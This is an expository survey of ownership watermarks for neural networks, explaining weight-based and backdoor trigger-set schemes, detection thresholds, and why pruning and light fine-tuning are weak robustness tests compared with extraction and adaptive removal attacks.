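# Pruning and light fine-tuning as robustness tests for neural-network watermarks

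## What is a model watermark, and what does it mean to call one robust?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. A model watermark is a hidden mark that the owner of a network puts into it so they can later prove that somebody else's model is a copy. Watermarks on the text or pictures that a model generates are a separate subject and use different methods.

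Researchers have proposed model watermarks since 2017. They usually call their schemes robust, meaning roughly that a thief cannot remove the mark without spoiling the model. Much of the evidence for robustness comes from two tests, pruning and light fine-tuning, which engineers also do to models for innocent reasons. How much these tests can show depends on how the marks work and on what "robust" means.

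### The ownership problem

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, noted that a very deep image classifier took several weeks to train on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, even with the latest graphics processors of the time. Copying the trained model only requires copying a file of weights. In a scenario from an IBM patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an insider or a piece of malware leaks the file, and a competitor uses it to open a rival service. A paying customer could also pass a model on in breach of the licence. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the extended version of the Uchida paper, leaves aside whether copyright law protects trained models at all. A watermark supplies evidence of a model's origin, but it doesn't settle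 how a court would treat that evidence.

A checksum of the weights can't reliably identify a copied model, because anyone can train the copy a little further, as Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) explain in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. The weights change and the checksum no longer matches, but the model classifies as well as before. A watermark therefore has to survive changes to the weights.

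Watermarking schemes fall into two main families. A weight watermark is embedded in the model's parameters or activations (the intermediate values a network computes), and the owner needs access to the suspect model's internals to read it. A trigger-set watermark is embedded in the model's answers to a secret set of inputs, and the owner checks it by sending those inputs as ordinary queries. Many papers call these "white-box" and "black-box" watermarks, respectively.

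Querying a suspect model is a more practical way to check for a watermark than inspecting its internals. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) observe that a thief is unlikely to allow inspection unless there is a lawsuit. IBM's Marc Stoecklin made the same point about stolen models running on remote servers in VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage*.

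### Reading bits out of the weights

Uchida and colleagues believed their watermark was the first for a neural network, and later weight watermarks build on it. Their host network is an image classifier with convolutional layers, which consist of filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the image and respond to patterns in it. The layer they used most has 64 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights.

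To read the mark, the owner first averages the 64 filters position by position, which gives a list of 576 numbers, w. Averaging makes the result independent of the filters' order, which a thief could shuffle without changing the model's answers by rearranging the next layer to match.

The owner then multiplies w by a secret matrix X, which has one row for each bit of the message and 576 columns. In the version that worked best, random draws from a standard normal distribution fill the matrix. Each row gives one sum, and the sign of the sum is the bit:

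bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ ≥ 0, and bⱼ = 0 otherwise.

In a toy case, the three averaged weights are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, and the secret row is 1, −2, 0.5. Multiplying each weight by the matching entry in the row and adding the products gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.425, which is positive, so the bit is 1. To someone without X, the weights look like any other weights.

Writing the mark means arranging for all these sums to have the right sign, and the owner does this during training. Training ordinarily minimises a cost E₀ that measures mistakes on the task. Uchida and colleagues minimise E₀ + λEᵣ, where

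Eᵣ = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)]

and yⱼ is the j-th sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the sigmoid function. The extra term is large when a bit has the wrong sign, still noticeable when the sign is only barely right, and close to zero when the bit is right by a wide margin. The constant λ, 0.01 in their experiments, sets how hard the term pulls. Readers who know some machine learning may find this backwards, since the formula is that of a simple classifier with X as its weights. Here X stays fixed and the network's own weights do the moving.

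The mark barely affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the network with a 256-bit mark misclassified 7.97% of test images, against 8.04% for the same network without one. Uchida and colleagues attribute this to large networks having far more parameters than the task needs. Many different settings of the weights therefore do almost equally well, and the extra term only has to steer training towards one that encodes the owner's bits. Forcing the bits into an already trained network, by shifting its weights without regard to the task, had raised the error from 8.04% to 10.57% by the time every bit read correctly. The message should have fewer bits than there are averaged weights.

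### Teaching the model secret answers

Adi and colleagues built their watermark from a backdoor, a known security flaw. A backdoor is a hidden behavior trained into a model so that it gives a chosen wrong answer on particular inputs and behaves normally on everything else. An attacker might use one to fool a face-recognition system, but it can also serve as an owner's signature.

They collected 100 abstract images unrelated to the classifier's task and assigned each a random class, such as "automobile". During training they added two images from this trigger set to every batch of 100 ordinary ones, and the network memorised their labels. On CIFAR-10, the marked model gave the assigned label to all 100 trigger images, while an unmarked network did so for 7. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.81% with the mark and 93.42% without it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes,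 an unmarked network gave the assigned label to 1 of the 100 trigger images.

In any such scheme, somebody could take a stranger's model, feed it odd pictures, record its answers and present the list as a secret key. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment, which the owner publishes before any dispute. Nobody can read the trigger set from the commitment, and the owner cannot change the set afterwards.

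In the same year a group at IBM described three other ways to choose the secret inputs. Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, are the source of what later papers usually call Zhang's schemes, and the patent by Gu and colleagues, four members of the same group, gives worked examples:

- In the "content" variant the owner stamps something meaningful onto ordinary training images. A photograph of a car with the word "TEST" on it becomes an "airplane".
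- In the "unrelated" variant the secret inputs come from a different domain altogether, such as a handwritten figure 1, again with the answer "airplane".
- In the "noise" variant the owner adds random (Gaussian) noise to a car, and the answer is once more "airplane".

The model still classifies a car as a car when the image has no stamp or noise. The main difference from Adi's scheme is that the secret inputs all share one planned answer, while the answers for Adi's 100 images are spread across all the classes. This difference affects how often an innocent model is mistaken for a stolen one.

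### How many right answers prove a copy?

Both families measure the evidence by watermark accuracy, which is the share of secret inputs that a model answers as planned or, for a weight watermark, the share of hidden bits that the owner reads correctly. A freshly marked model scores at or near 100%. An unmarked model, trained independently without the watermark, scores above zero because it gives some planned answers by chance. The owner therefore needs a decision threshold, a watermark accuracy above which to declare that a model carries the mark. In *REFIT*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021) call a scheme verifiable only if marked models give the planned answers far more often than any model that never trained on them.

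The threshold is easy to work out by hand for a simple case. Suppose there are 100 secret inputs and 10 classes, and the owner accepts a 5% risk of accusing an innocent model. An unmarked model hits each planned answer with probability 0.10. If the hits are independent, its watermark accuracy averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03. A normal distribution has 5% of its mass more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is

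0.10 + 1.645 × 0.03 ≈ 0.15.

For a 100-bit weight watermark, each bit has a 50% chance of matching by luck. The fraction of bits that match by luck averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the same calculation gives about 0.58.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, measured the thresholds because they found that the papers proposing the schemes gave no method for setting them. For each scheme, they generated 100 secret keys of length 100, tested them on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, fitted a normal curve to the scores and took the 5% point as the threshold. Their values are shown here next to the hand calculation, with 10 classes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

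| Scheme | CIFAR-10, by hand | CIFAR-10, measured | ImageNet, by hand | ImageNet, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 0.149 | 0.1504 | 0.006 | 0.0066 |
| Zhang, unrelated | 0.149 | 0.1485 | 0.006 | 0.0074 |
| Zhang, content | 0.149 | 0.0717 | 0.006 | 0.0018 |
| Zhang, noise | 0.149 | 0.4867 | 0.006 | 0.0229 |
| Uchida | 0.582 | 0.5798 | 0.582 | 0.5817 |

The match is close for Adi, for Uchida and for the unrelated images, and poor for the other two. The likely reason is that the secret inputs share one planned answer. In the content test on CIFAR-10, the secret inputs were cats with a white square in the corner and the planned answer was "dog", but an unmarked model presumably still classifies these as cats. With heavy noise, an unmarked model may put most of the images into one class, and if that class is the planned one, the score rises sharply. The hand calculation assumes that the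 100 answers are independent, but in this case they behave more like a single answer repeated. An owner who used the textbook threshold of 0.15 with noise images would wrongly identify unmarked models as their own far more often than one time in twenty.

Even where the numbers agree, 5% is a lenient standard for an accusation of theft. The exact binomial sum for Adi's scheme with 10 classes demands 28 planned answers out of 100 if the risk is to be below one in a million. On ImageNet the 5% threshold becomes slightly absurd: 0.0066 of 100 inputs is less than one input, so a single lucky answer would convict, and an innocent model gives at least one with a probability of about 9.5%. (The normal curve fits badly when the expected number of hits is a tenth of one.)

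Watermark accuracies therefore can't be interpreted without their thresholds. A model that gives half the planned answers in Adi's scheme on CIFAR-10 is a copy beyond reasonable doubt, but one that yields only half the correct bits in Uchida's scheme can't be distinguished from an unrelated model. When Uchida and colleagues read an unmarked network, they got 53.1% of the bits wrong.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and the price of an attack

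Magnitude pruning sets a model's smallest weights, by absolute value, to zero. Engineers use it to make networks smaller, for instance to fit them on a phone. Uchida's layer of 64 filters has 36,864 weights, and pruning it at a rate of 60% keeps the 14,746 largest and sets the rest to zero.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on less data and with smaller steps than before. It is the standard way to adapt a model to a related task. Uchida and colleagues considered it the most likely attack because people do it all the time, often with no thought of a watermark. Whoever runs the test chooses the size of the steps, a setting called the learning rate.

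A removal attack is any procedure that brings watermark accuracy below the threshold while keeping the model useful. The second condition is necessary because, as Adi and colleagues point out, setting every weight to zero removes any watermark but also destroys the model. Evaluating an attack therefore requires two numbers, the watermark accuracy after the attack and the utility loss, which is the drop in accuracy the attack causes on the model's ordinary task. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking* (2019) likewise describes the attacker's two goals as removing the watermark and keeping the functionality of the marked model.

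"Useful" also needs a numerical threshold. Lukas and colleagues allowed a utility loss of at most five percentage points, so a thief who starts from their CIFAR-10 model, which has an accuracy of 94.2%, must end with at least 89.2%. This limit is a convention, and a rather generous one. A thief who wants to compete with the original service might not accept that much loss, but one with no other way to get a decent model might accept more.

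### Robust against any attack

Lukas and colleagues also wrote down what robustness means. Let M̂ be the marked model, T the secret key, E(T, M̂) the message that the owner reads from the model with that key, and Δ the share of matching bits between two messages. A scheme is robust if, for a small ε,

Δ( E(T, M̂), E(T, A(M̂)) ) ≥ 1 − ε

for *any* watermark removal attack A. In practice the decision threshold does the work of 1 − ε.

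The definition covers any attack A, and pruning and fine-tuning are only two examples. A may also alter the inputs before they reach the model, or leave the stolen weights unchanged and train a new model on the stolen model's outputs, which is called model extraction. A may also be adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows how the scheme works and lacks only the secret key.

The robustness condition alone is too easy to meet, because a reading procedure that reports "mark present" for every model would satisfy it. Lukas and colleagues therefore pair it with integrity, the requirement that an unmarked model not yield the message, and combine the two in a game. A referee flips a coin and gives the owner either the attacked copy or an unmarked model. The attacker wins if the owner can do no better than guess which it is.

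Three years earlier, Adi and colleagues had defined a similarly strict requirement called unremovability. It covers adaptive attackers, because it assumes that the attacker knows a watermark exists, knows the algorithm that made it, has the marked model and the sealed commitments, and can look up correct labels. A scheme is secure if every efficient algorithm with this knowledge and access has only a negligible chance of producing an equally accurate model that fails the watermark check.

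They also proved that their construction is unremovable *if* the backdoor is what they call a strong one. Part of being strong is that anybody who can remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger set could, in the same time, have produced an accurate model from any starting point, including a useless one. Removal therefore has to be about as much work as training from scratch. The cryptography in the proof is sound, but the proof doesn't show that a real network with 100 memorised abstract pictures has this property. The evidence for robustness therefore has to come from their experiments, which concentrated on fine-tuning.

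Robustness to "any attack" has to assume some limit on the attacker's resources, because a thief with the owner's data and computers could train a model without the watermark from scratch. Adi and colleagues therefore limit the attacker's running time. Lukas and colleagues allow unlimited computing power but restrict the attacker to labels for at most a third of the training set. Chen and colleagues also prefer to limit data, arguing that someone with enough data to train a good model has little motive to steal one. Within these limits, the attacker can use any method.

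### What a passed test is worth

To measure robustness, let R be the lowest watermark accuracy that any permitted attack on a given marked model can cause while keeping utility loss within five points. Calling the watermark robust means that R is above the decision threshold.

An experimenter can run only some of the possible attacks. Suppose the watermark accuracy is 0.95 after pruning and 0.98 after fine-tuning. Since R is a minimum over all attacks, these results establish only an upper bound, R ≤ 0.95. R could still be 0.94 or 0.05 if an untried attack lowers the accuracy that far. A claim of robustness needs a lower bound, a guarantee that R does not fall below the threshold, and this requires a proof. Lee and colleagues draw this distinction and note that the papers on trigger-set watermarks had all relied on experiments.

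The situation is lopsided. Further tests can push the upper bound down or leave it where it is, but they can never push it up. Ten passed tests do not add up to a lower bound, although ten strong and varied attacks that fail are certainly better evidence than two weak ones. In the other direction a single result is enough. If one permitted attack gets Adi's watermark on CIFAR-10 down to 0.12 at a cost of two points of accuracy, then R is at most 0.12, the threshold is 0.15, and the claim is false for that model, however many other attacks the mark has survived. (When Lukas and colleagues ran a large set of attacks on eleven schemes, every scheme fell to at least one.)

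An experimental claim of robustness is therefore only as good as the attacks used to test it, and the scheme's inventors normally choose those attacks.

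## Which attacks do watermark papers test against?

Pruning and fine-tuning both appeared in the first paper on model watermarks, by Uchida and colleagues, who reasoned by analogy with image watermarks. A watermark on a photograph should survive compression, cropping and resizing, and they named fine-tuning and compression as the equivalent operations for a neural network.

For fine-tuning, they trained a network with a 256-bit mark, then trained it again without the extra term that writes the bits. One run used CIFAR-10 for both rounds, and the other used Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of objects in 101 categories, for the first round and CIFAR-10 for the second. They could still read every bit correctly. Compressing a network can involve pruning, quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) and a lossless coding step, but they tested only pruning because it has the greatest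 effect on the weights. All 256 bits survived when they pruned 65% of the weights in the marked layer, and 254 survived at 80%. They called this sufficient because earlier work on compressing two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and VGGNet, had pruned the convolutional layers at rates between 16% and 78%.

Uchida and colleagues left two harsher attacks for future work. In the first, a thief writes a second watermark over the original. In a preliminary trial, this flipped 30.9% of the bits in the layer they used most, about 79 of 256, whereas pruning at 80% had flipped only two. The owner could still have recognised the model, since 69% of the bits matched and an unmarked network rarely matches more than 55%. In the second, a thief rebuilds the network in a different shape that computes the same function, which they thought could be a severe attack.

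### Ordinary handling and deliberate removal

Both tests are justified because customers fine-tune and prune models in normal use, and a mark that disappears when they do is worthless even if nobody is trying to remove it. Adi and colleagues point out that companies that train models to order often let the customer fine-tune them later as more data comes in. Users also fine-tune models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) imitates this by fine-tuning marked models on a different set of tasks, and with one camera view instead of two. A mark that fails a test like this can be rejected without further experiments.

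*A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness* (de Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "mundane" operations, which people perform in normal use, from malicious ones, which are designed to defeat the mark. After reviewing three weight watermarks, the paper concludes that researchers had tested robustness only against mundane changes, on the unspoken assumption that no thief would attack the mark. That is slightly too harsh, because one of the three schemes, DeepSigns, had also been tested against overwriting, which nobody does by accident. The paper's example of a malicious change is shuffling the neurons within a layer, much as a thief might shuffle Uchida's filters. Shuffling serves no engineering purpose, so a researcher who only imitates normal use would have no reason to try it.

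Fine-tuning can be routine or an attack. An engineer who fine-tunes a model to improve it at some task picks settings that preserve what it has already learned, and stops when it works. A thief can pick the harshest settings that leave the model usable. The thief can't track the owner's watermark accuracy, because measuring it takes the secret key, but could watermark another model with the same scheme and practise on that. A watermark accuracy reported "after fine-tuning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenter chose the settings.

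### How the list of attacks became standard

Adi and colleagues tested their trigger-set watermark against strong attackers, who could use as many training images, and as many passes through them, as the owner had used. They defined four kinds of fine-tuning. The mildest updates only the last layer, and the most disruptive replaces the last layer with random numbers and then retrains the whole network. All four used the learning rate from the end of the original training, when it was at its lowest.

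They also planted a second trigger set, as a thief might do to claim ownership of the model, and retrained marked models on new datasets. After they retrained a CIFAR-10 model on STL-10, another collection of small photographs, and restored its original output layer, it still gave 72 of the 100 planned answers. They did not test pruning.

The University of California, San Diego group behind DeepSigns, which can hide a mark either in a network's activations or in its answers, then turned the practice into an explicit recommendation. In *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*, Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues (2018) wrote that anyone validating a watermark should test it against "(at least) three types of contemporary attacks", namely fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting. Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019) repeated the paragraph almost word for word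 in *BlackMarks*, which introduced a new scheme. Both papers also define robustness as the ability to withstand "model modifications such as pruning, fine-tuning, or WM overwriting". The phrases "at least" and "such as" leave room for other attacks, but a definition that names three tests makes it easy to run only those three and call the scheme robust.

Some watermarks failed these tests. In the 2018 comparison by Chen, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues, Adi's watermark failed to survive fine-tuning on at least one benchmark, although Adi and colleagues had reported that it survived fine-tuning. The two experiments were quite different, though. The 2018 comparison used 20 secret inputs where Adi and colleagues had used 100, and it used different networks. Of the trigger-set watermarks it tested, only DeepSigns and Zhang's unrelated images survived overwriting on every benchmark. DeepSigns,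 the group's own scheme, came out best overall.

Authors also tested against new attacks as they were published. *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2021) tested fine-tuning, pruning and a recent attack called query modification, in which the thief passes every incoming image through a second network that removes stamps and noise. Query modification cut the watermark accuracy of Zhang's stamped images to between 11% and 15%, while Sun and Xue's scheme kept 85% on one network and 100% on another.

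The new scheme adds an extra class to the classifier, reserved for the secret inputs. A ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, gets an eleventh class, "apple". A thief who opened the file would find eleven outputs instead of ten and could presumably delete the last one without any training. None of the three tests covers this attack.

### Eleven schemes and six attacks

Lee and colleagues took 11 trigger-set schemes from leading publication venues and checked which of six attacks each scheme's original paper had tested. By their account, all six attacks already existed when each scheme first appeared.

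| Attack | What the attacker does | Schemes tested, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the stolen model further on ordinary images | 8 |
| Pruning | Sets the smallest weights to zero | 8 |
| Evasion | Spots the owner's secret inputs as they arrive and gives random answers | 3 |
| Model extraction | Trains a new model on the stolen model's answers | 1 |
| Ownership piracy | Plants a second trigger set and claims the model | 4 |
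| Ambiguity | Crafts inputs that already get the desired answers and presents them as a key | 4 |

Ten of the 11 schemes had faced at most three of the six attacks, and one of those ten had faced none. The other scheme, which was designed to survive model extraction, had faced five. The paper's text says that nobody had ever tested model extraction, but its table records a test on this scheme. Three of the 11 schemes come from Zhang's paper, so the eight schemes tested against fine-tuning come from six of the nine papers. The counts for pruning are the same.

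The imbalance is greater than the table suggests, because piracy and ambiguity attacks leave the owner's watermark in place and give the thief a rival claim. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge could settle such a dispute by asking both sides for a working model without any watermark, which only the owner can supply. (An owner who trained the watermark in from the start would first have to train an unmarked model, but has the data to do it.) The other four attacks try to stop the owner from recognising the model. The 11 schemes had faced 20 tests of this kind in total, and 16 of them were fine-tuning or pruning.

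Lee and colleagues then ran the missing tests. They put each of the 11 watermarks into classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, for a total of 55 marked models. Their attacker has the stolen model and half of the test images but no training data, and knows that the model carries some watermark. An adaptive attacker also knows how the scheme makes its secret inputs, but not which images the owner started from. An attack counted only if the model's accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points. For pruning, they tried six rates from 5% to 80% and kept the lowest watermark accuracy among the pruned models that stayed within this limit.

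Lee and colleagues counted how many marks would fail at thresholds from 10% to 80% watermark accuracy, rather than working out a threshold for each scheme from unmarked models. The totals depend heavily on which threshold is used. Some marks were also weak before any attack. The extraction-resistant scheme started with a watermark accuracy of only 15.54% on CIFAR-10, so the attacks had very little to remove.

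### Recent papers

Lee and colleagues first posted their criticism in 2021, and the older set of tests is still in use. For example, *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) tests whether fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation can remove a trigger-set watermark. Its secret inputs are ordinary images put through JPEG-like compression, which discards fine detail, and they all share one planned answer. On CIFAR-10, watermark accuracy was 98.10% after fine-tuning and above 95% after 90% pruning, and the watermark survived quantisation until Yang and colleagues cut the weights to 2 bits each. The fine-tuning ran for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) but updated only the last layer. Adi and colleagues had left that variant out of their piracy results as one of the easy cases.

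The paper also goes well beyond the old list, with 11 ways of altering the queries and three kinds of model extraction, each in two versions. In the extraction tests on CIFAR-10, the copies kept a watermark accuracy between 85% and 99%, but the best copy classified only 72.32% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 88.12% for the marked model. On all four datasets, every copy was at least 15 points less accurate than the original, so none would have counted under the five-point limit that Lee and colleagues used.

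One copy of the traffic-sign classifier recognised 3.74% of the signs and gave the planned answer to 100% of the secret inputs. It may have been giving that answer to every input. These extraction attacks failed to produce a useful model, so they are weak evidence about successful ones.

The conventional tests also appear in standards documents. MPAI, an organisation that develops standards for AI-based data coding, evaluates three ways of tracing a network: Uchida's weight watermark, a trigger-set method, and a method that records or replaces the weights at secret positions. It tests each against random noise in the weights, fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and overwriting, but not against model extraction or adaptive attacks.

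Some of these tests are easy to pass. MPAI fine-tuned two image classifiers for one to ten extra epochs. Across all three methods, model performance changed by at most 0.1%, and the watermarks hardly changed either. Fine-tuning that changes a model so little can't be expected to remove much of a watermark.

Pruning has the opposite problem at high rates, because it damages the model too much. Uchida's watermark could be read without error at every pruning rate up to 90%, but the relative change in performance on VGG16, the larger classifier, was already 10.9% at a rate of 50% and reached 476% at 80%. The 476% presumably refers to the error rate, since accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%, and the error rate would then have grown almost sixfold. Nobody would steal a model that damaged, so reading the watermark perfectly at 80% doesn't show that it would survive theft.

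Several other recent papers rely on similar tests of removal:

- *DeepTracer* (2025) reuses Adi's four kinds of fine-tuning and adds pruning, quantisation and retraining for a new task. On two of its three datasets the mark disappeared only at a pruning rate of 100%, which leaves nothing to protect.
- *RandMark* (2026), a scheme for large general-purpose vision models, bases its claim on fine-tuning for classification and segmentation (labelling the regions of an image) and on pruning.
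- *MeMark* (2026) marks spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. Its tests are a new output layer, fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation, plus 90% pruning followed by 250 steps of fine-tuning.
- *ArmSSL* (2026) explicitly considers an attacker who knows about the watermark and wants to remove it, and gives that attacker fine-tuning and pruning. The fine-tuning updates all layers at what the paper calls a high learning rate.

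In work on language models, *EmbTracker* (2026) likewise tests fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning up to 60%.

These papers are too few and too haphazardly chosen to show how common the practice is now, and there are clear exceptions to it. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) tests fine-tuning but focuses mainly on forged and overwritten marks. *VertMark* (2026), on language models, includes extraction and backdoor removal among its attacks. *SEW* (2026) tests attacks that first try to recover the secret trigger.

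*Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) tests against one of the longest lists of attacks. The scheme gives every customer a differently marked copy, so customers can collude by comparing their copies to look for the differences, a risk that a single shared mark avoids. The paper tests this collusion, evasion, Neural Cleanse (a method that reconstructs backdoor triggers), gradient-based removal and parameter reconstruction, as well as the usual pruning and fine-tuning. *T2S* (2026) designs its watermark from the start to survive model extraction, an attack that ten of the 11 schemes in Lee's table had never been tested against.

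## Why do watermarks usually survive pruning?

Engineers prune a network to make it smaller while keeping its answers the same, so they want a method that disturbs it as little as possible. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Lookahead*, show that magnitude pruning does this for each layer taken alone. Let W be the grid of weights in a layer, and M a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and deletes the rest. For a fixed number of surviving weights, keeping the largest ones minimises

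‖W − M⊙W‖,

which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the deleted weights. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.) This number also limits how far the layer's output can move. For an input x,

‖Wx − (M⊙W)x‖ ≤ ‖W − M⊙W‖ · ‖x‖.

The bound holds for every input, including the owner's secret ones. A trigger-set watermark consists of the answers the network has learned to give to those secret inputs, just as it has learned answers for ordinary photographs. Pruning that barely changes the network's outputs will therefore mostly preserve the watermark too.

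Small changes can still add up over many layers, and pruning at high rates damages a network. Park and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits with four hidden layers of 500 units each. Before any retraining, magnitude pruning could delete 46% of the weights with no loss of accuracy and 70% with a loss of under 1%. Their method, which also takes the neighbouring layers into account, could delete 62% and 80% within the same limits. A pruning rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has changed, and becomes a worse one as compression methods improve.

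### What pruning does to a hidden bit

The same reasoning applies to a weight watermark. In the toy example of Uchida's scheme, the weights 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05 gave a weighted sum of 0.425, which reads as a 1. Pruning the smallest weight, 0.05, removes a third of the weights but lowers the sum only to 0.4, so the bit is still a 1.

A real watermark spreads each bit over hundreds or thousands of weights. Suppose these weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. Deleting the 50% that are smallest in magnitude removes only about 7% of their total squared size. Deleting 80% removes about 35%, and deleting 90% about 56%.

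In an unmarked network, the sum behind a bit is as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose the owner's training has pushed the sum for one bit up to 3, measured in units of the unmarked sum's standard deviation. The sum is large because the weights tend to agree in sign with the secret numbers that multiply them. On the bell-curve assumption, this agreement is stronger for larger weights, so each weight contributes on average in proportion to its square. If pruning removes a fraction f of the weights' total squared size, the sum drops to about 3(1 − f), with a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)).

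| Weights deleted | Squared size removed | Sum for the bit (3 before) | Chance that the bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 50% | 7% | 2.8 ± 0.26 | practically none |
| Smallest 80% | 35% | 1.9 ± 0.48 | about 1 in 45,000 |
| Smallest 90% | 56% | 1.3 ± 0.50 | about 1 in 250 |
| Random 80% | 80% | 0.6 ± 0.40 | about 1 in 15 |

Uchida and colleagues compared these ways of choosing weights and also tried deleting the largest first. The watermark weakened most slowly when they deleted the smallest weights first, which they explained by the small contribution of those weights to the sum. At a pruning rate of 80%, they found two wrong bits out of 256. This is more than the illustration predicts, presumably because some bits started with a margin below 3.

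Papers differ in what they mean by "pruning". Lukas and colleagues describe their weight pruning as random, and *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020), which proposes another weight watermark, also deletes weights at random. If the weights follow a bell curve, random pruning at 80% removes more than twice as much of their total squared size as magnitude pruning at the same rate. It presumably also does more damage to the model's performance on its ordinary task.

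### Pruning 55 marked models

Lee and colleagues pruned their 55 marked models at six rates from 5% to 80%. Only seven models fell below 80% watermark accuracy while staying within the five-point limit on utility loss, and only two fell below 40%.

Even these counts overstate the attack's success. Three of the seven models carried the watermark designed to survive model extraction, and all three were already under 80% before pruning. One of them, the CIFAR-10 model that started at 15.54%, is also one of the two below 40%. The other model below 40%, a handwritten-digit classifier marked with DeepSigns, fell from 100% to 39%. With ten classes, the hand-calculated threshold is about 15%, so the owner could probably still have recognised it.

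Pruning erased some watermarks on TinyImageNet. It cut the watermark accuracy of DeepSigns from 100% to 2%, but the pruned model also lost too much ordinary accuracy for the attack to count as a success.

They also tried an adaptive version of pruning that selects parameters by what they do instead of by their size. The attacker makes imitation trigger images, then compares how the network's units react to an imitation and to an ordinary image. The attacker prunes the parameters with the largest differences first, choosing only from the fully connected layers.

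Adaptive pruning broke the watermarks in five models that had withstood ordinary pruning. The digit classifier marked with Zhang's unrelated images kept a watermark accuracy of 99.38% after ordinary pruning but only 17.22% after adaptive pruning. On traffic signs, the same mark fell to 0.81%, but the model lost too much accuracy for this to count as a successful attack. Adaptive pruning could also be less effective than ordinary pruning. It left the DeepSigns digit classifier's watermark accuracy at 81%, while ordinary pruning had reduced it to 39%.

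Lee and colleagues found adaptive pruning weaker than their other adaptive attacks. This is likely because many units that react to the secret images also help process ordinary ones, so deleting them harms the network's performance on both.

### Survival at what accuracy?

A claim that a watermark "survives 90% pruning" should be reported with the model's remaining accuracy, as MPAI's badly damaged classifier showed. *X-Mark* (2026) marks collections of medical images so that their owner can recognise models trained on them. Its watermark accuracy stays at 100% at every pruning rate up to 98%, while the model's ordinary accuracy gradually falls. The paper attributes the watermark's survival to the model being more confident about marked images than about ordinary ones. This may be right, but a badly damaged network that gives the planned answer to every input would also score 100%. Pruning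 an unmarked model at the same rate and testing it on the same images would help distinguish between these explanations.

The two attacks in this experiment are pruning and fine-tuning only the fully connected layers. Neither uses knowledge of how the watermark works, although the paper presents the experiment as a test of resistance to adaptive attacks.

The original pruning result has a similar gap, because Uchida and colleagues pruned only the layer that held the mark and gave no accuracy for the pruned network. The compression rates they used for comparison came from a method that retrains the network after pruning, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. Their test shows that the mark is durable, but not how well a thief's pruned network would still work.

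Some papers report both how well the mark survives and how well the model still works. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* found a difference between its own mark and Uchida's only at pruning rates where the model's error was already unacceptable, and therefore called the two equally robust. It also found that long messages in some layers could still be read without a wrong bit after the model's error had risen too far, and recommends shorter ones. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (2024), which tested models that locate objects in pictures, reports that magnitude pruning could hardly remove the mark without ruining the detector. This result is much more useful than a pruning rate alone, although it covers only magnitude pruning, the mildest way of choosing which weights to delete.

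### Marks that pruning cannot reach

Some schemes survive pruning by design. *Structural Watermarking to Deep Neural Networks via Network Channel Pruning* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2021) proposes storing the message in the shape of the network. A convolutional layer produces one channel for each of its filters. The owner removes some channels from each layer, and the fraction removed encodes a few bits of the message.

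In one of their settings, each layer carries two bits, and the fraction of channels removed ranges from 0 to 0.7. The owner divides this range into four intervals of 0.175, one for each pair of bits, and removes the fraction at the middle of the matching interval. The pair "10" is the third of the four, so its fraction is 0.4375, and a layer with 64 channels loses 28 and keeps 36. To read the mark, the owner recovers the fraction by comparing the 36 remaining channels with the original 64. Storing a 32-bit message across 16 layers barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 92.70% before and, after fine-tuning, 92.64% or 92.72%, depending on how the owner chose the channels.

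Zhao and colleagues argue, without running an experiment, that weight pruning and fine-tuning cannot harm a watermark stored in the number of channels. They are right, because setting weights to zero leaves that number unchanged. For the same reason, passing these tests is not evidence that the watermark would survive a thief's attempt to remove it.

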